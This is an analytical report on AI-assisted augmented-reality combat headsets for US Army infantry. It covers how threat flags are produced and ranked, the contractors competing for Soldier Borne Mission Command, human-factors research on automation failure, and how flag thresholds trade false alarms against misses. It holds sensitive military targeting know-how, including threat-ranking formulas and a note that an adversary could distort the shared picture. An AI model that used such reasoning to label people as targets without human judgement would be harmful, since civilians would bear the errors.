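# AI-assisted augmented-reality displays for soldiers: what the machine should prioritise and how soldiers can contest it

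## How an augmented-reality combat display works and where the machine judges

An augmented-reality (AR) combat display is a see-through headset that overlays information on a soldier's view of the world. This can include simple information, such as a compass bearing, a route or a teammate's position, and more ambitious features, such as live drone video or a warning that a person nearby may be armed. The US Army has pursued such a display for its infantry since 2018. Several companies are building headsets for its current effort, Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC), and the Army has not yet chosen one to produce.

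Fighter pilots have flown with symbols in front of their eyes for decades, and some Army night-vision goggles already include a little augmented reality. Software that interprets the scene is newer. A label such as "armed person" is an interpretation, unlike a compass bearing, which is a measurement. When the label is wrong, the soldier wearing the display (the operator) may have no way to notice.

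A cue is a mark that directs the operator's attention to a place or object, such as an arrow at the edge of the lens. A flag is a cue that also shows a machine judgement about the object, such as "armed person". Aided target recognition is software that detects and labels possible targets for a person to confirm. Machine prioritisation is the broader use of software to determine which items appear, in what order and how prominently. A display can therefore prioritise without flagging anything, for instance by showing only six of forty map symbols. A false alarm is a flag on something that is not a threat, and a miss is a failure to flag a threat.

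### One flag from sensor to soldier

In an invented example, a squad approaches a village at dusk. A man stands at an upstairs window 200 metres away, holding something long, and a moment later a red outline with the words "armed person" appears in one operator's view. The Army and its contractors have described most of the hardware used in such a system. They have said much less in public about the software that turns the camera image into an outline, so this section's account of that software relies on how detection software generally works.

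The display depends first on what its sensors can pick up. DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, an entry in the annual report of the Pentagon's operational test office, lists the parts of SBMC's predecessor: thermal and low-light cameras, a compass, a body-worn computer, a data radio, and a wireless link meant to bring the picture from the rifle's sight into the display. EagleEye, a helmet that the US defence company Anduril has developed with its own money, adds sensors facing the rear and flanks and others that pick up radio signals, according to Overt Defense's *AUSA 2025* (2025). All of these sensors have blind spots. Ordinary window glass blocks most of the heat radiation that a thermal camera records, so a man behind a closed window may not show up in the thermal image. A radio detector finds transmitters, so it will miss a gunman with his radio off and may pick up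 a farmer with a phone. The operator cannot see these blind spots, because an empty display looks the same whether the room is empty or the sensors cannot reach into it.

The next step is detection, typically by a neural network trained on many example images. For each video frame, the network outputs many candidate boxes, each with a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to contain an object of interest. The software discards every box that scores below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.50 and the box around the man at the window scores 0.48, the later steps do not process him. The display does not mark him, and the operator has no list of near misses to check.

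Suppose he scores 0.60 and the software keeps him as a detection. It then has to classify him by choosing a label from a fixed list. Many detectors find and label objects in a single pass, but these are still two judgements, and either can be wrong on its own. If the list holds only "armed person" and "unarmed person", a man with a curtain rail has to be labelled as one or the other. Unless the designers chose to show the difference, the lens displays "armed person" whether the classifier gave that label 0.55 or 0.98. The operator also cannot tell from the label whether the shape of the object or the man's posture tipped the score.

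Police officers, allied militia and, in some places, ordinary householders carry rifles, so a person can be armed without being a threat. The label "threat" adds a further judgement about intent, which cameras cannot measure.

Anduril's systems do much of this work using Lattice, the company's software platform for connecting sensors and interpreting what they record. The Congressional Research Service's *Army’s Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)/Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC)* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, quotes Anduril's description of Lattice as using machine learning to "detect, track, and classify every object of interest in an operator's vicinity". Someone has to specify beforehand what counts as "of interest".

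Lattice also merges one soldier's data with data from elsewhere. According to Overt Defense, Anduril claims that an EagleEye wearer can follow a threat even when terrain or a building blocks the line of sight, because other sensors on the network can still see it. In the example, suppose a drone reported a man with a rifle behind the same house twenty seconds earlier. The software must now determine whether he is the man at the window. If it mistakes two men for one, one of them disappears from the display, and if it mistakes one man for two, the squad prepares for an enemy who does not exist. The drone's report may also be out of date, since a man walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 30 metres in twenty seconds. An outline drawn through a wall can look live even when it is based on an old report, and the operator, who has never seen the man, has nothing to check it against.

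The display shows teammates at the positions their own equipment reports, so no classifier has to recognise them. This is generally safer, but if a friendly soldier's radio dies, his marker disappears. The classifier may then label him "armed person", which is accurate but doesn't show that he is friendly.

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control platform, a related system, provides some evidence of how data sharing works in the field. It is built around Lattice and combines more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. In a simulated battle at Fort Irwin, California, in 2026, soldiers used tablets to follow friendly forces, vehicles and buildings in real time. Some temporarily lost access to parts of the platform when connections failed, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned the tablets.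 A soldier can put down a tablet and use a whiteboard, but a headset that loses its connection leaves old marks, or no marks, in front of the eyes. The Congressional Research Service also warns that an adversary who gained control of SBMC could distort the shared picture or make the system misidentify people, possibly causing friendly or civilian deaths, though it reports no such incident.

By this point there may be thirty candidate items and room on the lens for five, so the software ranks them. Public accounts of SBMC and EagleEye give little detail on how. A simple rule would multiply the probability that an item is a real threat by the harm it could do and divide by its distance. If the man at the window has a probability of 0.6, a harm value of 1 and a distance of 200 metres, he scores 0.0030. A possible machine-gun position at 600 metres, with a probability of 0.3 and a harm value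 of 5, scores 0.0025 and ranks below him. Without distance in the formula, the order reverses, with the machine-gun position scoring 1.5 and the man 0.6. Neither rule is obviously wrong, and choosing between them is a tactical judgement that an engineer may have made months before the patrol. The operator sees only the top five items and is not told that others were left out.

Drawing the flag introduces errors of its own. To put an outline on the right window, the system must measure exactly where the operator's head is pointing. At 200 metres, an error of one degree moves the mark about 3.5 metres, which can be enough to put it on the neighbours' window. A solid box may also cover the man's hands, which the operator most needs to see.

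The type of display also affects how well an operator can check the marks. With see-through glasses, the operator sees the street directly, with the marks on top. Anduril's next SBMC design uses digital night vision, in which cameras feed small screens close to the eye. Quay Barnett, who runs the company's soldier-equipment business, said in DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army’s Soldier Borne Mission Command program* that this allows the same overlays by night as by day. But at night the operator has no direct view under the overlays. Removing every mark leaves a camera picture, which is much better than a labelled one for checking a flag but still depends on what the camera recorded.

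The soldier then responds by looking harder, ignoring the flag, warning the squad, taking cover or firing. Each earlier stage can lose some of the armed people present, and invented figures can again illustrate how many. If detection catches 90% of armed people, classification labels 90% of those correctly, merging handles 95% of the remainder correctly and ranking puts 90% of those left on the lens, then 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 69%, reach the soldier as correct flags. Almost a third are lost, although no single stage loses more than 10%.

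The operator's response also goes back into the network. L3Harris (2025), which makes Army night-vision goggles and is working with Anduril, describes its goggle as a two-way connection between soldiers, uncrewed systems and command posts. Anduril says in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Anduril Brings AI-Powered Display to New EagleEye Army Helmets* that EagleEye wearers can send out drones, call for artillery or other fire, and control robots. So if the operator accepts the flag and passes it on, another squad may receive it as a soldier's report. Unless the designers made the system keep the flag's history, that squad won't see that it began as a score of 0.55 on a man with a curtain rail.

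### The Army's programme and its competitors

SBMC replaced the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), a headset that Microsoft developed under a 2018 agreement worth up to $22 billion. In April 2025 the Army let Anduril take over Microsoft's contract, cancelled the next IVAS test and renamed the follow-on effort SBMC, according to DOT&E. C4ISRNET's *US Army will mothball 10000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals* (2026) reports that nearly 10,000 IVAS headsets will stay in storage after soldiers found them hard to wear and no better than existing equipment, and that about 400 of the final version will inform the new design.

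According to the Congressional Research Service, Anduril's SBMC contract is worth $159 million and that of Rivet, a start-up in Washington, D.C., is worth $195 million, for 18 months of prototyping. It is unclear whether a third company, Elbit Systems of America, also has a contract. DefenseScoop counts it among the firms that the Army picked for the programme, but the congressional briefing lists no contract for it, and Terrill (2026), in *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*, calls Rivet one of two contractors.

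Anduril built its first-phase system with Meta and Oakley's military brand. DefenseScoop reported in August 2026 that it consists of glasses, a sensor bar that folds down over them at night, a small computer, a battery and a controller, and that the display itself weighs about 110 grams. Soldiers of the 75th Ranger Regiment tried the system at the company's Seattle test site that summer. Barnett said the number of first-phase systems was in the "low hundreds" and at first described them as delivered, but the company later clarified that it still owns them and that they were not formal deliveries under the contract. Barnett also acknowledged that the fold-down bar is not the right design for night use. The company says the digital design that replaces it in the second phase should widen the field of view by about 70% over current night-vision equipment.

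Rivet's Hard Spec is a pair of toughened smart glasses, closer to ordinary eyewear. Rivet's chief executive, Dave Marra, told Terrill that by October 2026 the company had delivered its first 70 prototypes to the Army and raised $55 million from investors. If his account is right, Rivet is ahead of Anduril on formal deliveries, though that doesn't show how well either company's device works.

Twenty-Six Defense, the new trading name of Elbit's American business, unveiled Primex in October 2026. Primex is a light headset that combines low-light and thermal images with augmented reality (Terrill, 2026, *Twenty-Six Defense unveils new soldier-worn tech*). The company stresses that it already makes night-vision goggles for the Army and that it built Primex from technology already used in the field. Its research director, Ernie Basic, has separately said of the firm's SBMC work that a soldier could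 use a drone's feed to see what is behind a house and then cue a squad to another location. In his description a person does the cueing, which is more modest than having software pick out the threat and probably easier to check.

EagleEye overlaps with all this and is easy to confuse with it. Anduril unveiled it in October 2025 as a family of helmet, visor and glasses versions. Majumdar (2025) reported in *Anduril promotes new AI-based combat helmet for Australia* that, according to the head of the company's Australian branch, EagleEye meets the Army's SBMC requirements by design and the Army would test it in 2026. In a further variant, L3Harris joins its existing binocular goggle to Lattice. Munoz wrote in *Special Report* that the two companies planned to have this prototype ready for the Army's Project Convergence exercise in summer 2026. A claim about "Anduril's headset" may therefore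 refer to any of several devices, which have different sensors and give the wearer different views of the world.

Anduril expects the next milestone, the second-phase test, to begin in late January or early February 2027, and says it will deliver 170 prototypes for it. Barnett told DefenseScoop that the Army could narrow the field and award a production contract in fiscal 2028, which starts in October 2027, though this is a contractor's estimate. A House Armed Services subcommittee has asked for a Government Accountability Office report on how the Army is buying SBMC, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Wants Closer Look At Army’s SBMC Program*.

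### What works, what is on trial and what is still a plan

The best-established functions involve the least machine judgement. Night vision and thermal imaging are in service, and the Fort Irwin exercise showed that soldiers could share the positions of friendly forces on tablets, with interruptions. Troops have also used an Army surrogate for SBMC. A photograph caption by Montanaro (2025), in *Soldier Borne Mission Command Surrogate System C1M1 2025*, describes a platoon leader in Louisiana using the device while coordinating squad leaders by radio. Another caption by Montanaro describes soldiers with the same equipment preparing to launch a reconnaissance drone. These captions are evidence that soldiers could use the surrogate in an exercise, but not that they fought better with it.

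The new headsets are still being tested, and there is little public evidence of how well they work. As of August 2026, Anduril was still waiting for the Army's permission to quote what the Rangers thought of its prototype. There is even less evidence for automatic threat flags. Anduril says that EagleEye alerts its wearer to hidden or immediate threats, and Army Technology repeats the claim, but neither the company nor the Army appears to have published how often these alerts are false alarms or how many threats they miss. Until someone does, the flag in the village is best treated as an advertised capability.

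Other functions are further off. Barnett told DefenseScoop that Anduril is spending its own research money on voice control and sees a large role for "frontier models", the most capable general-purpose AI systems, running on equipment that soldiers wear. At Rivet, Marra envisions a soldier commanding an AI agent, which in turn commands the drones and robots. MIT Technology Review reported on 18 May 2026 that Anduril plans to use a language model to handle spoken commands, and also plans for drone-strike recommendations that the chain of command would have to approve.

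Both plans would add judgements to the chain. If a soldier asks aloud for "the nearest threat", the language model has to decide what counts as a threat and whether "nearest" means in a straight line or on foot before any ranking starts. A strike recommendation involves a judgement about what to do as well as what is there. The commander who has to approve it may be kilometres from the village, with a label, a location and a proposed weapon on a screen, and no chance to look up at the window as the operator could.

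## Deciding which judgements the machine may prioritise

The same chain of software can produce both an arrow at the edge of the lens, which loses an operator a second or two if it is wrong, and a strike recommendation, which may lead a commander to kill the wrong person if it is wrong. An official who has to approve a headset therefore learns more from asking what the software does at each point than from asking how automated it is overall. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have had a standard way of doing this since 2000.

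### Four functions that software can take over

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automation into four functions. Software can gather information, for instance by highlighting part of an image, and analyse it, for instance by combining several readings into an assessment. It can also select a decision and carry it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. When selecting a decision, software with little autonomy offers the person several options. Software with more autonomy picks one and goes ahead unless the person objects, and at the highest level it acts without asking.

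In the invented village, an arrow pointing to the upstairs window directs the soldier's attention, so it counts as information gathering. The label "armed person" is analysis. The instruction "Call mortar fire on this house" would mean the machine had chosen an action, and a weapon that turned and fired by itself would be carrying one out.

The degree of automation can differ between tasks. The defence company Thales built a target tracker for the British Army's Ajax reconnaissance vehicle. *From man to machine* (Cranny-Evans, 2026) describes how a crew member selects an object and the weapon system then follows it. Tracking is almost fully automated, but a person still chooses the target.

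Ranking threats is harder to classify as either analysis or decision. Sorting thirty items by estimated danger is analysis, and if the result only tells the operator where to look first, it stays close to directing attention. But a ranked list of threats looks a lot like a list of targets, and a soldier with three seconds to spare may use it as one, in which case the same software is in effect helping to decide. Designers need to settle which use they intend, because there is some evidence that failures do more damage once the machine starts choosing actions.

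### What happens when a more automated system fails

Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work within a function or extended to a later function. For each experiment they calculated a rank correlation, which runs from −1 (more automation always went with worse results) to +1 (always with better). The average was +0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for work after the automation had failed and people had to take over. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. People's awareness of the situation also tended to fall as automation increased (average −0.29), although it tended to rise in two of the eleven experiments that measured it.

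Six of the experiments compared help with analysis to help with choosing an action. Among these, the correlation rose to +0.68 for routine work and fell to −0.90 after a breakdown. The researchers argue that people who choose the action themselves stay familiar with the situation, so they can carry on when the help disappears.

The −0.90 figure is weaker evidence than it seems. It appears to come from only two experiments, since the others in the group did not report performance after a breakdown. It also reflects only whether differences were statistically significant, not how large they were, so it can't be converted into extra mistakes per patrol. And "breakdown" here meant that the aid stopped altogether. A headset that mislabels a man with a curtain rail as an "armed person" is still running, so the operator has no signal that it is time to take over.

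Two other experiments involved tasks closer to weapons use, though both were controlled and neither used a headset. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024) summarises one in which participants selected engagements with and without an automated aid. A reliable aid made them faster. When a highly reliable aid failed, their accuracy fell more if it had recommended decisions than if it had only supplied information. A less reliable aid hurt performance in both cases. In the other experiment, *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), the computer found and identified the target while the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task this way than under full automation.

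Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study control rooms, doubt that the pooled result applies to experts doing complicated work. They pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. One of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Another, with air traffic controllers, found no effect of automation on any measure. Airline pilots did better with more automation in routine flight, but their experiment gave no figure for how they did when the automation failed.

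Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then reported an experiment of their own in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, in which licensed nuclear power crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale simulator. With more automation, the crews had better situation awareness and handled failures no worse.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that this experiment had not tested their claim. They said the "failure" was a valve in the plant that did not close, while the computerised aid kept working. An aid that helps people manage faults could well improve their response to one. The experiment also had only eight crews in each condition and no measure of routine performance, and its awareness measure tested crews on which readings mattered rather than on their current values. The crews'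 own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop. However, Wickens and colleagues accept that their pooled evidence lacked real operators in real settings, and they call the question open.

Their criticism of the nuclear experiment and the complaint about students both seem right, because an infantry patrol resembles neither a student's computer task nor a control room where a crew can consult a procedure. There is also less evidence about recommendations than about diagnoses. *Transparent systems, opaque results* notes that most research on what makes people depend on decision aids has used aids that diagnose. For a headset, the line between analysis and decision is therefore a reason for caution and something to measure in trials, rather than an established law.

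The language models that Anduril wants to build into its headset add to the uncertainty. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) argues that generative AI automates all four functions at once, and that nobody knows whether this strengthens, weakens or changes the classic effects.

### Five tests for handing over a judgement

The four functions show where a judgement sits in the chain, but they don't settle who should make it. An arrow towards gunfire and an arrow towards a "suspicious" man both direct attention, and most people would want to treat them differently. Five questions help to separate them:

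- Is a person too slow to make this judgement unaided?
- Can the soldier check the answer in the time available?
- What does a wrong answer cost, and can anyone undo it?
- Does the judgement concern an observable fact, or a person's legal status or intention?
- How reliable is the machine at this judgement in this setting?

Speed is the easiest factor to estimate. An attack drone flying at 25 metres a second covers 300 metres in twelve seconds, and a soldier who is looking elsewhere may lose most of that time. A man who stands at a window for a minute leaves the soldier time for a second look. The risk of noticing the drone too late is a good reason to want an alert, but it alone is not enough to decide whether the machine should also choose the response.

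A check is most useful when it draws on evidence the machine did not use. An operator who heard a shot can compare the sound with the display's arrow, but one who looks at the same blurred thermal image that produced a label will tend to repeat the machine's mistakes. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models mathematically what happens when people treat the machine's judgement as independent of their own, even though both rest on much the same information. When the overlap is severe, the machine alone does better than the assisted person whenever it is more capable than the person. Someone who weighed the overlap correctly would always add something to the machine's judgement. These results are theoretical, and soldiers may behave differently. They can support more automation, but they also support giving the operator a different source of evidence, such as a direct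 view or a teammate at another angle.

The harm from a mistaken priority depends on what the soldier does next. Looking at the wrong window wastes a moment, running for cover from a harmless drone may expose the squad to someone else, and firing a shot is irreversible. Designers also have to consider the harm from moving an item down the list, since a soldier can dispute the ranking of a drone at the top but not that of a doorway the display leaves out.

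The distinction between fact and status matters partly because of how these systems learn. Someone labelling training images can mark a rifle in a photograph, but cannot see whether a person in it intends to attack. At best, the labeller can use what that person did later. The software then learns whatever tended to come before attacks, such as running or digging beside a road, even though farmers dig there too. Legal status also depends on conduct and context that the image often does not show.

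Reliability has to be measured for each judgement and place. Stewart Macpherson, head of digital strategy at Thales UK, told Cranny-Evans that algorithms can do well in "sunny day scenarios", but sensors have to work day and night and at every range. Functions can also fail together. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) tested simple highlighting alongside more advanced automation in an air traffic simulation. Reliable highlighting could help people when the advanced automation failed. When the highlighting failed too, people noticed less, apparently because they had relied on it to direct their attention. A headset whose arrow, label and recommendation all come from one detector also risks having them fail together.

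Scoring the five answers and adding them up would be a mistake. A camera cannot detect intention, however fast the software is, so people should keep making judgements about intention even if those judgements do well on every other question.

### Ten judgements and where they belong

The placings below come from reasoning through the five questions, because there is too little evidence from headsets to base them on trials. "Contested" means informed people could accept the questions and still place the judgement elsewhere.

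| Judgement | What the machine may do | Main reason | Contested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming drone | Alert at once and put it at the top | There are seconds to react, sensors can measure the flight path, and a false alert usually costs little | Alert: no. Automatic jamming or firing: yes |
| Direction of gunfire | Mark the bearing with its margin of error | It is a physical measurement, echoes mislead the ear, and several soldiers can compare what they heard | No |
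| Friendly positions | Show each reported position and its age | Teammates' equipment reports it, but an old marker misleads and a missing one does not mean "enemy" | No |
| Suspected mine | Flag it and rank it high; leave "route clear" to people | A false alarm costs time, while a miss can kill | Flag: no. Searching less where no flag appears: yes |
| Weapon in someone's hand | Point to the object as a "possible weapon" | It is observable and the soldier can often look, but tools and phones resemble weapons at a distance | Yes |
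| Hostile intent | Show measured behaviour, such as a car's speed; give no verdict | No sensor measures intention, and the error may be fatal | Yes |
| Civilian status | Prompt a check for signs of protection, such as raised hands; never label anyone a lawful target | Status depends on law and context that the camera may not record | Yes |
| Order in which to look | Rank physical hazards by a rule the unit knows | There are more items than a person can scan, and a wrong glance is cheap | Yes |
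| Order in which to engage targets | Nothing; the soldier or squad leader sets it | It depends on the mission, nearby civilians and the squad's plan | Yes |
| Strike recommendation | Gather evidence and answer the commander's questions; do not propose the strike | Nobody can undo it, and a distant commander has little to check it against | Yes |

The evidence needed for a judgement about mines depends on how the judgement is worded. *Army researchers modernize breaching for ground platforms through AI-enabled explosive hazard detection* (Lafontaine, 2026) describes a US Army prototype that detects, classifies and reports explosive hazards in real time. The Army has mounted it on a military vehicle, a robot dog and an eight-wheeled robot, and plans to try it in more climates and kinds of ground. Soldiers told "There may be a mine here" would look or go round, while soldiers told "There is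 no mine here" would cross. The second statement therefore needs far stronger evidence, even with the same sensors and model. Soldiers may also take an empty display to mean that there is no mine, when the system has made no such judgement.

Whether the machine should prioritise possible weapons is the hardest of these questions to decide. Software may pick out a rifle barrel in poor light before a tired soldier does, and the soldier can then look for himself. But a wrong label could lead him to mistake a rake for a rifle. Marking the object rather than labelling the person limits the claim to what the evidence supports.

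People who want aids for judging hostile intent can point to ongoing research, such as *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, which discusses making these aids more transparent. It describes three levels of transparency: low gives basic information about the system, medium explains the reasoning behind its advice, and high adds an estimate of confidence. The explanation is probably more useful than the estimate to a soldier at a checkpoint. If the display says "The car has not slowed in the last 100 metres", the soldier can check that and consider other causes, such as failed brakes. The soldier can't check "Hostile, 85%" against anything in the street, because the number describes the model.

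Civilian status is an unusual case among the contested judgements because software might protect people by recognising a stretcher or raised hands. A cue that can only prompt restraint is appealing, but soldiers may come to treat its absence as permission to fire, even when a surrendering man's hands are hidden behind a wall. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) similarly warns that autonomous weapons aimed at people would endanger wounded, sick or surrendering combatants. The risk is smaller with a headset because a soldier still decides whether to fire, but the recognition problem is much the same.

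### How much ranking to hand over

The hardest of these questions is whether to let the machine set an order of priority, because both sides have a good case and companies are already building the software.

Overload is the main argument for going further. Macpherson told Cranny-Evans that Ajax carries 28 sensors, more than a human operator could follow. If one person looked at each sensor's picture in turn for two seconds, a full round would take 56 seconds, and something visible in one picture for ten seconds would be missed about four times in five. A real crew shares the work and combines some of the pictures, so this exaggerates the problem, but adding drone feeds would make it worse. A display that lists items by distance, or by when they appeared, is also ranking them, possibly by a worse rule.

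The US Army wants AI to let commanders make "human decisions at machine speed", as Heininger (2025) puts it in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*. In exercises at Fort Carson, Colorado, the 4th Infantry Division trained AI models to search sensor data and nominate targets, and the commander then decided whether to order fire. Supporters of this approach can fairly say that without AI, a tired officer would search the same data more slowly, and would also make mistakes and leave things out.

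Thales's DigitalCrew, a software package for armoured vehicle crews, shows what a ranking rule might look like. It already detects hot or moving objects with an algorithm that uses no machine learning, tracks them with other algorithms, and classifies people and vehicles with a neural network that gives a confidence level. Janes (2025) reported that Thales was integrating the package on German Boxer vehicles and had tested it in a Middle Eastern desert in 2024. Threat ranking is a later addition. Macpherson, in *Thales’ DigitalCrew® enables the modern soldier to fight faster and smarter*, says it will assess each potential target by its type, such as a tank, a drone or a commercial vehicle, and by whether it is moving towards or away from the crew.

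Both of the rule's inputs are observable, and a crew could learn it in a minute, but it could go wrong in predictable ways. A tank reversing behind a ridge to fire from cover is moving away. An anti-tank team lying still is neither approaching nor moving away, and a family driving towards the vehicle to escape the fighting is approaching. Thales may well plan to handle such cases, but it doesn't explain how in its public description.

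The company is fairly open about how much remains to be shown. Cranny-Evans lists threat assessment among tools at a low level of technical readiness. In January 2026 Macpherson said that Thales was working on the ranking with the British Army's armoured vehicle trials unit and studying how crews think under pressure. He said it was "difficult to say" how much the software reduced their burden, according to Rozouvan (2026), in *IAV 2026*, and that an image full of boxes would overwhelm them. The benefit that justifies the ranking is therefore still a hypothesis, even for vehicles. Infantry would be a harder case, because one member of a vehicle crew can follow the list while another keeps scanning, but a soldier on foot has to do both, often while walking.

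Other companies are going beyond ranking. Savage reports in *Indra introduces new vehicle situational awareness system* that the Spanish firm Indra has a vehicle system that assesses threat levels and can suggest countermeasures. In the four-function model, suggesting a countermeasure is help with selecting a decision.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) makes the best-known case for restraint. Its *We cannot let AI be deployed on battlefield without oversight and regulation* acknowledges that decision-support systems can analyse vast amounts of data in seconds and recommend whom to target or detain, but lists military decision-making among three uses of AI that carry significant risks. Elsewhere, the ICRC argues that military AI often increases the danger to civilians. In April 2025 it issued 16 preliminary recommendations on decision-support systems, according to its *AI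 in Military Decision Making*. It also asks states to preserve human control and judgement in all decisions that put life and dignity at risk, and it applies this standard to autonomous weapons and to military AI generally.

Taken literally, that standard applies to ranking, because leaving a gunman off the display endangers the squad and putting a shopkeeper at the top of the list endangers the shopkeeper. A soldier can be free to decide in principle but still be choosing among five items that software picked. The time the software saves may not help him either if his commanders respond by expecting faster decisions.

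The overload argument also has a weak point, because armies cause some of the overload themselves. Joe Welch, the official in charge of buying the Army's command systems, told Heininger that the aim was to reduce the burden "that comes with the use of a lot of digital tools", but removing a feed would also reduce it. More automation can also make people less engaged. *Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants* found that occupants' eyes opened less widely and their pupils were smaller under high automation, and it suggests that they had become less engaged. Pupil size is an indirect measure, and cueing through two channels helped in the same experiments, so the findings are stronger evidence against leaving occupants passive than against giving them cues.

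On balance, the case for ranking is strong for physical hazards and weak for people. Sensors can measure signs of drones, gunfire and mines, and ranking these hazards in the wrong order usually wastes only a glance. A justified ranking of people would depend mostly on their intentions and status, which the machine cannot observe. A headset could therefore rank hazards in a list and mark people separately, without numbering them. The drawback is that the man at the window will sometimes be the most urgent thing in view, and the display won't put him first. Someone could reasonably consider that drawback too serious. Their case would be stronger if trials showed that ranking people helps squads notice gunmen sooner without leading them to fire at more of the wrong people.

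## Setting the threshold for flagging a threat

In the village example, the display did not flag a man who scored 0.48 because the threshold was 0.50. With a threshold of 0.45, it would have flagged him, along with some people carrying brooms and umbrellas. The right threshold depends on how common armed people are, how much harm each kind of mistake does, and how soldiers behave when some flags are wrong.

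### How one threshold produces both kinds of error

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, describes this choice. Suppose the software gives everyone in a street a score and flags those who score above the threshold. Armed people score higher on average, but the two groups overlap because someone with a half-hidden rifle may score low and someone carrying a rake may score high. Flagging an armed person is a hit, and failing to flag one is a miss. Flagging an unarmed person is a false alarm, and not flagging one is a correct rejection.

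Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but adds misses, and lowering it does the opposite. To reduce both, the designers need a detector that better separates threats from non-threats, perhaps with a sharper camera or more varied training images. Signal detection theory measures this separation as d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the two groups' average scores in standard deviations.

Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, give the standard rule for the threshold with the best expected outcome. Applied to flags, it is:

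flag a person when L > ((1 − p) / p) × (F / M)

L is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more likely this image would be if the person were armed than if unarmed. The base rate, p, is the share of people in view who are armed, so (1 − p) / p is the number of unarmed people for each armed one. F is how much worse a false alarm is than getting that person right, and M is the same for a miss.

The software should flag a man when the expected harm of leaving him unmarked exceeds the expected harm of flagging him. Let M be the harm of leaving him unmarked if he is armed, and F the harm of flagging him if he is not. If p is the probability that he is armed before the software processes the image, the odds are p / (1 − p). Processing the image multiplies those odds by L. This means flagging him when L × M × p / (1 − p) exceeds F.

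If one person in 100 is armed and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, L has to exceed 99. If a miss is 25 times as bad, L has to exceed only about 4. With that same weighting, the threshold rises to 40 in a district where one person in 1,000 is armed and falls to 0.36 where one in ten is. At 0.36, the software would flag people even when their image is evidence that they are unarmed, which few soldiers would want. The rule also doesn't account for how each extra flag makes the others harder to use.

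A detector's score is not a likelihood ratio and is easy to misread. Suppose half the people in the training images were armed and the scores are accurate for such images. A score of 0.60, like that of the man at the window, then means odds of 1.5 to 1, so L is 1.5. In a village where one person in 100 is armed, the chance that he is armed is only about 1.5%.

The weights given to a false alarm (F) and a miss (M) are value judgements, because a miss mostly endangers the squad and a false alarm mostly endangers the person flagged. If one miss in 20 led to a soldier's death, and one false alarm in 500 led soldiers to kill an unarmed person, someone who counts the two deaths equally would set M at 25 times F. These figures also depend on what soldiers do with a flag, so an arrow that only prompts them to look can have a lower threshold than a label they tend to act on.

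### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a patrol passes 1,000 people, of whom 10 are armed. The software flags 95% of the armed people and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On average, it flags 9.5 armed people and 49.5 unarmed ones, so only 16% of its 59 flags are right. Over a four-hour patrol, soldiers would see a flag about every four minutes.

Wrongly flagging only 1% of unarmed people would raise the share of correct flags to 49% if the detection rate stayed at 95%. But a threshold strict enough to cut false alarms to 1% also lowers the detection rate, to about 83% if the scores follow the bell curves that the theory usually assumes.

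| Version | Armed people flagged, of 10 | Unarmed people flagged, of 990 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector, loose threshold | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| Original detector, strict threshold | 8.3 | 9.9 | 46% |
| Better detector | 9.5 | 9.9 | 49% |

The strict threshold avoids about 40 false alarms and adds 1.2 misses. It is the better of the two settings if a miss is less than about 34 times as bad as a false alarm, so someone who considers a miss 25 times as bad should prefer it. The best threshold for that person lies between the two.

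Showing only the top of a ranked list adds a second threshold that nobody chose. If all 59 flagged people were in a market square and the lens had room for five, a perfect ranking would still hide at least four armed people whom the software had detected. If the ranking were no better than chance, on average fewer than one of the five people shown would be armed, and about 40% of the time none would be. The manufacturer could still truthfully report that its detector catches 95% of armed people, because that figure includes people the lens doesn't show.

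The cut-off for the list also depends on how many people are in view. A weak detection makes the top five in an empty lane, while a much stronger one drops off the list in the market. A counter reading "54 more" would at least show the operator that the list is incomplete, but not who is missing from it.

### Detectors away from their test images

The 5% and 1% in the example are invented because the real rates for headsets do not appear to be public. Recent work on related detectors suggests that rates measured on test images may not hold on patrol. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) notes that detectors often get substantially worse in surroundings unlike their training data. Its test case is camouflage, and it uses a dataset of 15 classes of uncamouflaged military vehicles. The review *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) distinguishes several causes,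 including changes in light or sensor, scene layout, and how common each kind of object is.

The mix of errors can vary too. *SULAND v2* (2026) compared detectors of surface landmines on familiar and unfamiliar terrain. In its examples from unfamiliar terrain, detectors missed mines and mistook background shapes and textures for mines, in combinations that differed between detectors. A buyer could not tell from a single accuracy figure which of these errors to expect. In the patrol example, if new terrain raised the share of unarmed people wrongly flagged from 1% to 5%, the share of flags that were correct would fall from 49% to 16%, even with the software catching as many armed people as before.

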